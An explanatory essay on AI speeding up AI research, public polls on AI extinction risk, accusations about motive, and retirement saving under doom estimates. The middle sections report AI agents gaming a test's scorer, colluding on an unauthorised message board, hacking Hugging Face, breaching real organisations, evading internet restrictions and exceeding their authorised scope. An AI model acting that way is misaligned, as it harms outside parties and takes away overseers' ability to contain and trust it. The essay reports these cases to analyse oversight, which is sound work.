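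Measures of how much AI speeds up AI development show smaller gains the closer they come to measuring actual progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and individual speedups don't translate directly into a faster company. By mid-2026 the typical engineer was producing eight times as much code as in earlier years, but Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The pace of model improvement only about doubled.

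Outsiders can't easily check even the figure of two. It depends partly on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the acceleration would give competitors "a roadmap". That is a good reason for secrecy if you fear a race, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

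OpenAI's data are more detailed and less alarming. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's frontier models gained 16.4 points a year after August 2025 on its internal version of an index made by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch's own estimate of the trend since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's progress was about 17% faster. The two periods overlap, so the comparison may hide some acceleration. Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 OpenAI employees would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep the best coding agents.

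Without help, the agents handled 79% of jobs monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra's initial training. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Another had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

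Whether a doubling leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much further progress it takes to double the pace again. Count the progress Anthropic made in a year before October 2025 as one unit, so that it now makes two units a year. Suppose that every two further units double the pace. The next doubling then takes a year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

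1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years.

In practice something would stop the process, but not necessarily before it had produced a superintelligence. If each doubling instead takes twice as much progress as the one before, the pace doubles once a year, which is very fast but not an explosion. If each takes four times as much, the wait between doublings grows from one year to two, then four. METR has seen one doubling, which is consistent with all of these futures.

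Alarmed readers think the fast version is likely enough to plan for. Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Christiano saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He put the chance of losing control over the next year at 4% when he joined OpenAI's board, so by "reasonable" he may not have meant likely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly under 50%. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers was more tentative. It says that some extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame.

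Sceptics point out that recent gains also came from enormous increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. METR found no strong evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Some forecasters who worry about AI had also expected less than METR found. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

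If Anthropic's pace doubles again in well under a year without a matching increase in computing power, and the gains extend to work that requires judgement, the case for an intelligence explosion will be much stronger. If the pace stays at about twice the old one while agents take over more of the research, the remaining human work is probably a serious bottleneck.

### What OpenAI's agents were after

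Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

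According to LeCun, OpenAI told agents to hack, they did, and a badly designed enclosure failed to contain them. Other incidents fit this description well. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that the company had misconfigured.

A weak enclosure explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it. OpenAI wanted to measure their hacking ability, and an agent that learns how the scorer works can raise its score without showing that ability. Mother Jones treats the attack as a prominent example of models putting good scores ahead of what their designers wanted. To a doomer, the attack closely fits MIRI's argument, because training strengthened something near the intended goal and the agents found a useful sub-goal that nobody had asked for.

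I think the attack supports the doomers' account of how goals go wrong better than their account of how the world ends. The motive METR describes concerns a test score, with no sign of a plan to gain lasting power or escape human control for good. The attack also counts somewhat against Alexander's hope that people would intercept a large conspiracy between AIs. These agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, but OpenAI didn't identify them as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended.

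A simulation can separate the two readings because its results don't depend on how well the model was contained. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The increase doesn't show that Astra is more inclined to start such attacks, because it may just be better at finishing them. Counting attempts as well as successes would help distinguish these explanations.

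There is much less evidence that alignment is improving quickly enough. OpenAI says the documented working time of its safety and alignment staff rose by 77% between January and September, partly because of the July attack, but working time doesn't measure results. Alexander hopes AIs will do much of the alignment work, and OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) likewise argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. So far, though, OpenAI's safety monitoring staff credit people with all the ideas they named. METR's staff found that the models couldn't usefully design a good test for a dangerous ability, which is a typical piece of safety research. If AI speeds up work that a computer can score but leaves this kind of work to people, capabilities will tend to improve faster than alignment.

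An optimist should expect attempts at unauthorised action to become rarer as models become more capable, even in tests that clearly state what is off limits. If attempts become more common, LeCun's explanation will be hard to defend. A decline would persuade a doomer only if the models couldn't detect the tests. This is another reason both sides want better tools for identifying a model's goals.

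### Whether people correct mistakes in time

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

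This looks a lot like the process that made aircraft safe. Something went wrong, nobody died, and companies gave up time and probably money to deal with it. OpenAI's tests found the problem with GPT-6.1 before the model was released to the public. Carlsmith expected warnings to have roughly this effect, whereas Soares expected people to waste them.

But the pauses were short, and most came after an incident. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. We can't tell from the dates alone whether that was enough time to fix the fault or whether OpenAI accepted more risk than it would have in September.

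Competition also continued. In September Amodei called for companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. During September and October Anthropic finished training another internal model. According to Tom's Hardware, it had said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. Training the model was consistent with that policy, but such a policy leads to a slowdown only if someone can verify that rivals are slowing down too.

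Anthropic has set itself a warning line, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August it said it had not reached the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the line. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic had crossed it by the time METR investigated.

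A warning threshold is of little use if the company that set it can't tell whether it has been crossed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. One of the problems was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR's reviews are encouraging in one respect, because an outside organisation found the mistakes and could report them publicly.

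But METR, unlike a bank examiner, has no legal right to inspect the companies it studies and gets access only because they choose to give it. Mother Jones reports that one author of the November study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires staff in that position to withdraw from the project. Mother Jones also reports that METR acknowledges strong social ties between its staff and AI company employees, though METR takes no money from the AI labs.

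The events of 2026 show that companies will stop for a few weeks after an embarrassing failure, but not whether they would stop if it meant falling far behind, or if the warning were a rising measurement instead of a break-in. Christiano now wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. The optimists would have strong evidence if a leading company crossed a threshold it had set in advance, let outsiders confirm this, and paused until its precautions were ready, even as its rivals continued.

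## Public opinion and accusations about motive

Millions of people saw the post on X in which Jacob Coxon explained his resignation from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his charge that both companies are "gambling with our lives". He warned that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

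Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed with him in public, which may have kept readers from dismissing this as one man's quarrel with his employers. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Inside a laboratory, a 10% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI can express deep uncertainty, but people outside heard it as a safety alarm. If anything, alarm is more reasonable here than it would be for an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, because passengers can refuse to board, while an extinction would also kill people who never use AI.

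Politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders, a progressive, proposed a ban on superintelligence. On 15 September he and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, backed the calls for a pause. Trump called the warnings a "hoax". He later met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Congress had little chance to act quickly because the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

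### What the polls asked

Politico and the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Many headlines gave the total of 63%. Interfax, a Russian news agency, reported that another 15% thought the risk was very low, 7% saw none and 15% had no answer.

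Figures from other polls range from 16% to about 75%. The lowest is from YouGov (2025). The highest from 2026 is 73%, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table also includes a Yahoo News survey from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a poll for the magazine The Argument from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and two older polls from YouGov (2023) and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

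| Poll | Date | Americans questioned | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Which things are "most likely to cause human extinction"? (up to three) | 16% chose AI |
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | October 2026 | Adults | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% said high |
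| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned are you that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News and YouGov (SmarterArticles) | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% said somewhat or very likely |
| Politico and Public First (The Blaze) | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% said at least moderate |
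| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov (Axios) | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | Could AI eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race? | About 75% said yes |

The two 2023 polls show how much wording matters. The same firm ran both, three and a half months apart, and the share who sounded worried rose from 46% to about 75%. Opinion probably didn't change that much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can agree that AI "could eventually" pose a threat and still not be concerned about it. Adding a condition to the question also raises the numbers. In a survey by the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to do humanity significant harm, but the question assumed that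 companies built it without proper safeguards.

People can also be concerned about extinction without expecting it, because an unlikely event can still be terrible enough to worry about. They insure their houses against fire for the same reason. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10%, so he thinks humanity will probably survive the decade. He would presumably still tell Quinnipiac that he was very concerned, which is the same answer Soares would give.

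Politico's answers are also vague because they have no probabilities or dates attached. A "significant" risk could mean 5% to one person and 60% to another. Only the 17% who called humanity's destruction almost certain gave an answer that clearly fits a doomer's view. Public First asked the same question in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, and the average for that answer across all six countries was 12%, according to the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax.

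### How much the fear weighs

Jain's poll suggests that many people who expect extinction don't give it much thought. Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two issues. Among all voters, only 6% included it. The poll ran in early summer, before Coxon's post.

More Americans worry about other risks from AI than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, roughly twice the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction. In Chapman University's annual survey of fears, conducted in the spring, AI made the top ten for the first time. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and the fear of it hurting the economy ranked seventh.

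Even when asked about physical harm, more people worry about humans than about AI itself. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to hurt humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. But most Americans still worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to a September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

Support for slowing AI down extends beyond people who fear extinction, since others may want it to protect jobs or elections. That support also began well before September. In the July 2023 poll, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. An AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% thought a slowdown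 would be good and 13% thought it would be bad (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

A full stop to development is less popular. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In Politico's poll, 48% chose a pause, but the question was gentler. It suggested that AI was already good enough, and the alternative was further development for "significant benefits". Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports similar results in the other five countries, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

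### A partisan gap opens

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026 the share of liberals had risen to 61%, while the share of conservatives was little changed at 44%.

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found a similar rise on a much milder question, whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share who were more concerned rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew finished the survey before Coxon resigned, so his post can't explain the split.

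Among liberals, fear of extinction rose 19 points and general dislike of AI rose 18. Some of them may be using the extinction question to say that they don't like AI or the people who sell it. That explanation doesn't fit conservatives, who warmed to AI in general but remained just as afraid that it would end humanity. Either way, as Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* remarks, majority opinion isn't a good guide to reality on this question.

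### Fear marketing

Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion when Hubinger made his statement. Many people took the statement for advertising, reasoning that a product that might kill everyone would sound very powerful. Others doubted that anyone who believed this would carry on with ordinary life.

Coxon told investors that Anthropic was irresponsible, and Hubinger told them that the company didn't know how to control what it was trying to build. These statements would be a strange way to advertise the company, even though their timing looks suspicious.

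The belief is also older than the companies. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Goedecke points out that Yudkowsky has published papers on the danger since at least 2008, seven years before OpenAI was founded. Goedecke is a useful witness because he finds the belief "too silly to credit" but still thinks that people who have spelled it out for two decades deserve to be treated as sincere.

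This is convincing about the people but less so about the companies, because a company can choose when and how prominently to repeat a sincere belief. People outside the companies have interests too, since MIRI depends on donations and its founder has a book to sell. But if the fear were mainly a sales technique, the highest risk estimates should come from those with AI to sell, and they come instead from Yampolskiy, who works at a university, and from MIRI.

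Even proof of a selfish motive wouldn't show that a warning was false. Suppose you put the risk at 5%, and you think a researcher is four times as likely to warn you if the danger is real as if it isn't. His warning should raise your estimate to

(4 × 0.05)/(4 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 17%.

If you then learn that he owns shares and would have given the same warning either way, his warning isn't evidence, and you have reason to go back to 5%, but not below it. If he also gave an argument, you can check it without trusting him.

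### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gets the rules that suit it. Large AI companies are usually accused of talking about extinction to get rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. If a safety audit costs $10 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends all its money.

Critics who question AI companies' motives can point to how OpenAI has approached regulation. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, from 2023, reports that OpenAI called for regulation in public while lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, noticed that OpenAI always limited its appeals to rules for artificial general intelligence, or for models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling.

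That is decent evidence of self-interest, but it doesn't fit the usual version of the charge, because a high threshold also exempts small rivals. It fits better with Vox's own explanation that technology companies expect regulation and support mild rules to avoid stricter ones. If Vox is right, the companies' public warnings make their private lobbying look worse, but are no reason to think the danger is invented.

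Neither version explains why MIRI wants a halt, which would forbid the companies' most important project. A badly designed halt could still help whichever company was ahead, by preventing the others from catching up. The sensible precaution is to stop companies from writing the rules. West's institute proposed something like this in 2023 in "Zero Trust AI Governance", which asks lawmakers to assume that companies won't regulate themselves.

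### A religion with computers

Some critics think doomers have reinvented religion. As these critics see it, doomers believe that a godlike being is coming, that it will bring paradise or the end of the world, and that a small group who have read certain books can influence which. Some of the language doomers use invites the comparison. Goedecke describes a view that researchers who can build an aligned superintelligence should work around the clock to "manifest God", for fear that someone else has already manifested the Devil. The group also has a founding text, Yudkowsky's "Sequences", which runs to over a million words.

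But a prediction can resemble a religious one and be true. Nuclear war closely resembles Armageddon, but nuclear weapons exist, and 55% of the people in YouGov's 2025 poll named nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction.

A more useful test is whether believers change their minds. Some do, including Carlsmith, who roughly doubled his estimate within about a year, and Hinton, who lowers his to allow for people who disagree with him. But the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project changed its estimates only a little after weeks of argument. The sceptics hardly changed theirs either, so if stubbornness is a sign of faith, both sides show it. The charge of faith also fits poorly with the AI Impacts survey, in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 10%, since most of the researchers surveyed have probably not read the Sequences.

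### Protecting profits

Non-doomers face the simpler accusation that they play down the danger because they make money from AI. At the assembly in Washington, Sanders said that a handful of the world's richest people make nearly all the decisions about AI and mainly want more wealth and power. Much of the public already thought so. When CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May 2026 why companies encourage people to use AI, large majorities chose gaining power and replacing workers (CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026)).

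Several opponents of a slowdown have a commercial interest in AI. In 2023 Sam Altman argued that people in democracies should cheer for OpenAI's success rather than that of authoritarian governments, and Microsoft's Brad Smith warned that China would race ahead if America slowed down. Jensen Huang, who disagreed with Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. LeCun has raised over a billion dollars for an approach that makes sense as an investment only if he is right about language models.

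The doomers' reply also applies to accusations against LeCun. He argued against fears of machine domination in 2019, when he worked for Facebook but long before he founded AMI Labs. Pinker, who has no AI company to protect, had made a similar argument in 2018. The argument is equally strong from either of them, so suspicion of LeCun's motives does not weaken it.

Critics also make contradictory accusations, that AI companies invent the danger to sell their products and that they hide it for the same reason. They can cite Altman for both, since in 2023 he signed the statement on extinction and also told people to cheer for OpenAI. Explaining everything a company says as good for business doesn't help anyone judge which of its statements are true.

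Motive matters most when outsiders can't check a claim and have to trust the company, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to make the companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

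## Whether to save for retirement if AI might end the world

People who doubt a doomer's sincerity often ask whether he still pays into a pension. The psychologist Paul Bloom asked this of a computer scientist who had told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of wiping out humanity in about ten years. According to the LessWrong post *You can't really bet on doom*, the scientist avoided answering, and Bloom suspected that the scientist's beliefs didn't affect how he lived.

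Business Insider interviewed six AI safety specialists in November 2026, and their savings don't line up with their estimates of the risk. Nate Soares, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above one half, has stopped contributing to retirement savings. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9% over a century and still saves. Adam Gleave, whose estimate is only 15%, saves more than he otherwise would. Andreas Kirsch thinks an AI disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely without precautions, but he hasn't changed how he saves. Mint adds that seven finance and AI experts had told Business Insider in January that people should keep saving even if AI transforms the economy.

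These choices are more consistent than they look, because how much a person should save depends on more than the probability of extinction.

### The saving rule

Economists describe the choice between spending and saving with an equation. It holds when a person can't do better by moving a little money from this year to the next, or back again:

*u*′(*c* now) = *b*(1 − *h*)(1 + *r*) *u*′(*c* next year).

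Here *c* is what the person spends in a year, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra well-being they would get from spending one more dollar. It falls as *c* rises, because people buy what they need most first. The factor *b* measures patience. If *b* is 0.98, well-being next year counts for 2% less than well-being now. The interest rate after inflation is *r*, and *h* is the annual hazard. The left side is the value of spending a dollar today, and the right side is the value of saving it, which earns interest but benefits the person only if they are alive to spend it.

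When *h* rises, the right side shrinks, and the person should spend more now until the two sides match again. How much more depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. Suppose that *u*′(*c*) = 1/*c*, so that doubling spending halves the value of the next dollar. With *b* at 0.98 and *r* at 4%, someone who faces no hazard should increase their spending by about 1.9% a year, which makes it 77% higher after thirty years. At Yampolskiy's evenly spread hazard of about 6.7% a year, planned spending shrinks by 4.9% a year and ends up at 22% of today's level. With the same hazard but *u*′(*c*) = 1/*c*², so that the value of an extra dollar falls faster, it ends up at 47%.

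Even someone as pessimistic as Yampolskiy should therefore save something for old age. One more restaurant meal this month adds little to a comfortable life, but the same money could pay for heating if they are poor when they are old.

### What survivors can do with the money

If someone saves $10,000 for thirty years at 4% a year after inflation, it grows to about $32,400. A 50% risk of extinction in the first decade, with none afterwards, halves the expected value to $16,200, as if the money had earned 1.6% a year. If the risk is 50% in each of the three decades, the chance of surviving all of them is one in eight, and the expected value falls to about $4,050, less than the saver put in.

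But a dollar may be worth more or less to the survivors than in an ordinary retirement. It will matter more if AI takes most jobs, since people may then have only their savings to live on, perhaps from the age of 45 rather than 65, and less if AI makes nearly everything cheap. Elon Musk predicts abundance, which he thinks could make conventional retirement savings unnecessary, according to Mint. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reports that he has also described a "universal high income".

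Let *s* be the chance of surviving until retirement, and let *m* be how many times as much a dollar is worth in those futures as it would be in an ordinary retirement. Saving is then as attractive as it would be without AI if

*s* × *m* = 1.

If the chance of survival is 50%, a saved dollar has to be worth twice as much in the futures where humanity survives to make up for the risk. If half of those futures are as rich as Musk hopes and money is useless in them, the dollar has to be worth four times as much in the other half.

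This explains Gleave's choice. With an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, a saved dollar has to be worth only about 18% more to him to offset the 15% chance that he never uses it. He thinks superintelligent AI could eliminate jobs and make future income uncertain, which can easily make savings that much more valuable. Part of his portfolio is in companies that supply AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that likewise hold AI shares as partial insurance against losing their place in the economy.

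### Is a 0.1% chance of survival a reason to save?

Yampolskiy's explanation, reported by the Greek site Imerazante, is that even a 99.9% chance of extinction leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and in that case he would rather not be poor. Taken literally, this is far too weak a reason to save, because at those odds the saver's $32,400 has an expected value of about $32. A dollar would have to be worth a thousand times as much as usual to make up for the low chance of survival.

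But the 0.1% is the chance of surviving a whole century, and Yampolskiy won't be saving for that long. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, his estimate leaves a 25% chance of surviving twenty years and a 13% chance of surviving thirty. The second figure is about the same as the one-in-eight case, so a dollar in retirement has to be worth about eight times as much as a dollar now. That is a lot, but it is possible for someone who would otherwise be destitute.

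His estimate also assumes that humanity doesn't fundamentally change course. If there is a 50% chance of a change that removes the danger, the chance of surviving thirty years rises to about 56% and the break-even value of a dollar falls below two. So Yampolskiy has a decent reason to save, and a better one than he gave. That reason would be much weaker if he thought most of the century's risk fell in the next decade or two.

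### How much less to save

People can also save part of what they normally would. A contributor to the forum discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests a simple rule, which is to save a percentage of your usual amount equal to the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you retire. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The contributor's calculations suggested saving somewhat more than the rule gives, and a good deal more if you expect to lose your job to AI soon.

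The saving rule also implies that the percentage is slightly too low. Suppose again that *u*′(*c*) = 1/*c*, and that someone with no other retirement income would normally save 20% of their earnings. With only a 50% chance of being able to use the money, they should save about 11%, slightly more than half as much, because the first dollars put aside for old age are the most valuable. They should save about 3% at a 13% chance, and $25 out of every $100,000 at a 0.1% chance.

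The table applies the same reasoning to the people Business Insider interviewed. It assumes that each retires in thirty years, that every catastrophe is fatal, and that "over 50%" means 50%. It spreads Yampolskiy's risk evenly over the century and places everyone else's entirely before retirement.

| Who | Estimate | Chance of surviving to retirement | How much more a dollar must be worth | What they do |
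|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% over a century | 13% | 8 times | Contributes the maximum |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% in his lifetime | 30% | 3.3 times | Plans much as he otherwise would |
| Nate Soares | Over 50% within ten years | 50% | 2 times | Has stopped contributing |
| David Krueger | Over 50%, potentially within five years | 50% | 2 times | Spends no time on retirement planning |
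| Adam Gleave | 15% over several decades | 85% | 1.2 times | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch | No figure for extinction | – | – | Has changed nothing |

The two with the worst odds are still saving, while the two who have stopped need a dollar to be worth only twice as much. Wealth explains some of this. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* reports that Soares told The Atlantic in 2025, "I just don't expect the world to be around". But he and Yudkowsky write on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that they would be financially fine even if they retired tomorrow and the world lasted into their old age. They conclude that their lack of contributions "isn't very informative", and they are right, because more retirement money would be worth little to Soares even if he expected to live to ninety.

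Yampolskiy is also well off, but for him that is a reason to save. He avoids luxuries, so he can contribute the maximum and still buy everything he wants, and he gives up very little today by saving. Mowshowitz says saving gives him and his family security and peace of mind now, whether or not he ever retires. Kirsch's main fear is a disaster that nearly everyone would survive, and survivors would need money. He understands why some researchers have stopped saving but wouldn't recommend it, because the future is so uncertain and people can still change it.

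### Kaufman's rule

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous pathogens, expects AI to bring serious changes within a few years. He takes this into account at work but largely ignores it at home, where he saves for retirement and raises his children for a world like that of the recent past. He admits that this seems to make no sense, but argues that most futures with extremely capable AI are either very good or very bad. If everyone ends up rich or dead, it won't matter how much he saved. His personal choices matter most if AI turns out to be no bigger a change than the internet, so he plans for that.

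This is a good rule for choosing between options that cost the same. Someone deciding between two pension funds, for example, can ignore the futures in which both are worthless. But saving leaves people with less to spend today, even if extinction follows. If the world Kaufman plans for has only a 10% chance of happening, people who save a dollar give up the certain benefit of spending it now for a 10% chance that it will help them later.

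A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* offers a more extreme version, arguing that if the universe had a 95% chance of vanishing overnight, you should plan for the other 5%, in which you would want your retirement savings. That is true, but mainly because nobody can get much out of their life savings in one night. Someone who expects the end in ten years has time to spend the money, so saving it is a real sacrifice.

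Kaufman's rule also depends on there being few futures between the extremes. If AI takes most people's jobs and governments do little to help, savings will matter more than in a normal world. They could also matter a great deal in a very good future if, for example, treatments that extend life are expensive at first.

### Money that isn't as locked up as it looks

People worried about AI sometimes keep their savings in ordinary accounts because they don't want to lock money away until they are old. Kaufman thinks this is often a mistake, at least in the United States. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) he compares an ordinary investment account with a Roth 401(k), a workplace plan in which people pay tax on their contributions but not on the growth. Withdrawals before age 59½ can bring penalties, but a saver can move the money into a Roth IRA, a similar personal account,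 and take out their own contributions without tax or penalty. After five years, other options include a series of regular payments or withdrawals for certain kinds of hardship.

Retirement accounts also have advantages that don't depend on reaching old age. Kaufman writes that bankruptcy law protects roughly the first $1.5 million, and that a person who loses a lawsuit can keep their 401(k), though not an IRA. Means tests for public benefits generally ignore retirement savings. Kaufman warns that employers don't allow every kind of withdrawal, that the accounts don't suit money needed soon, and that he isn't a financial adviser. The rules can change, so savers should check the current ones.

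The tax advantage is larger than it first appears, because savers with ordinary accounts pay tax even on growth that only keeps up with inflation. With 2% inflation and a 15% tax on the gain at the end, the $10,000 that earns 4% a year after inflation leaves about $28,400 in today's money in an ordinary account, compared with $32,400 in the Roth account. The extra 14% is worth as much to the saver as an increase in the chance of survival from 50% to 57%.

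An employer's contribution can matter far more. If an employer matches a worker's savings dollar for dollar, the money doubles at once, which exactly offsets a 50% chance of extinction. Someone who agrees with Soares's estimate but is less financially secure therefore has a strong reason to save at least enough to get the full match.

### Should doomers borrow or bet?

The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have often challenged doomers to put money behind their beliefs, as *You can't really bet on doom* recounts. Borrowing seems the simplest way. Someone who expects to be dead in ten years could take out an enormous thirty-year loan and never repay most of it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no bank would lend to someone who planned to spend the money and die, and that they won't lie about their plans to get a loan.

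The borrower must also start making repayments long before the catastrophe he expects. On a 30-year loan of $100,000 at 4% interest after inflation, he pays about $5,800 a year. After ten years, he has paid about $58,000, and if the catastrophe hasn't happened, he still owes another twenty annual payments.

Caplan got around the problem of trust by paying first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives until 2030. The bet is in effect a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% interest that extinction would cancel. If Yudkowsky invested the $100 at 4%, he would have $167 in 2030. He would lose $33 if humanity survived and have no use for the money if it didn't, so he gains only if he spends it before then. To be sure of covering the debt, he would have to set aside $120 at the start, so the bet is worth taking if the chance of having to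 pay is below 100/120, or 83%. Taking the bet therefore suggests that he puts the probability of doom above 17%, a threshold much lower than his real estimate.

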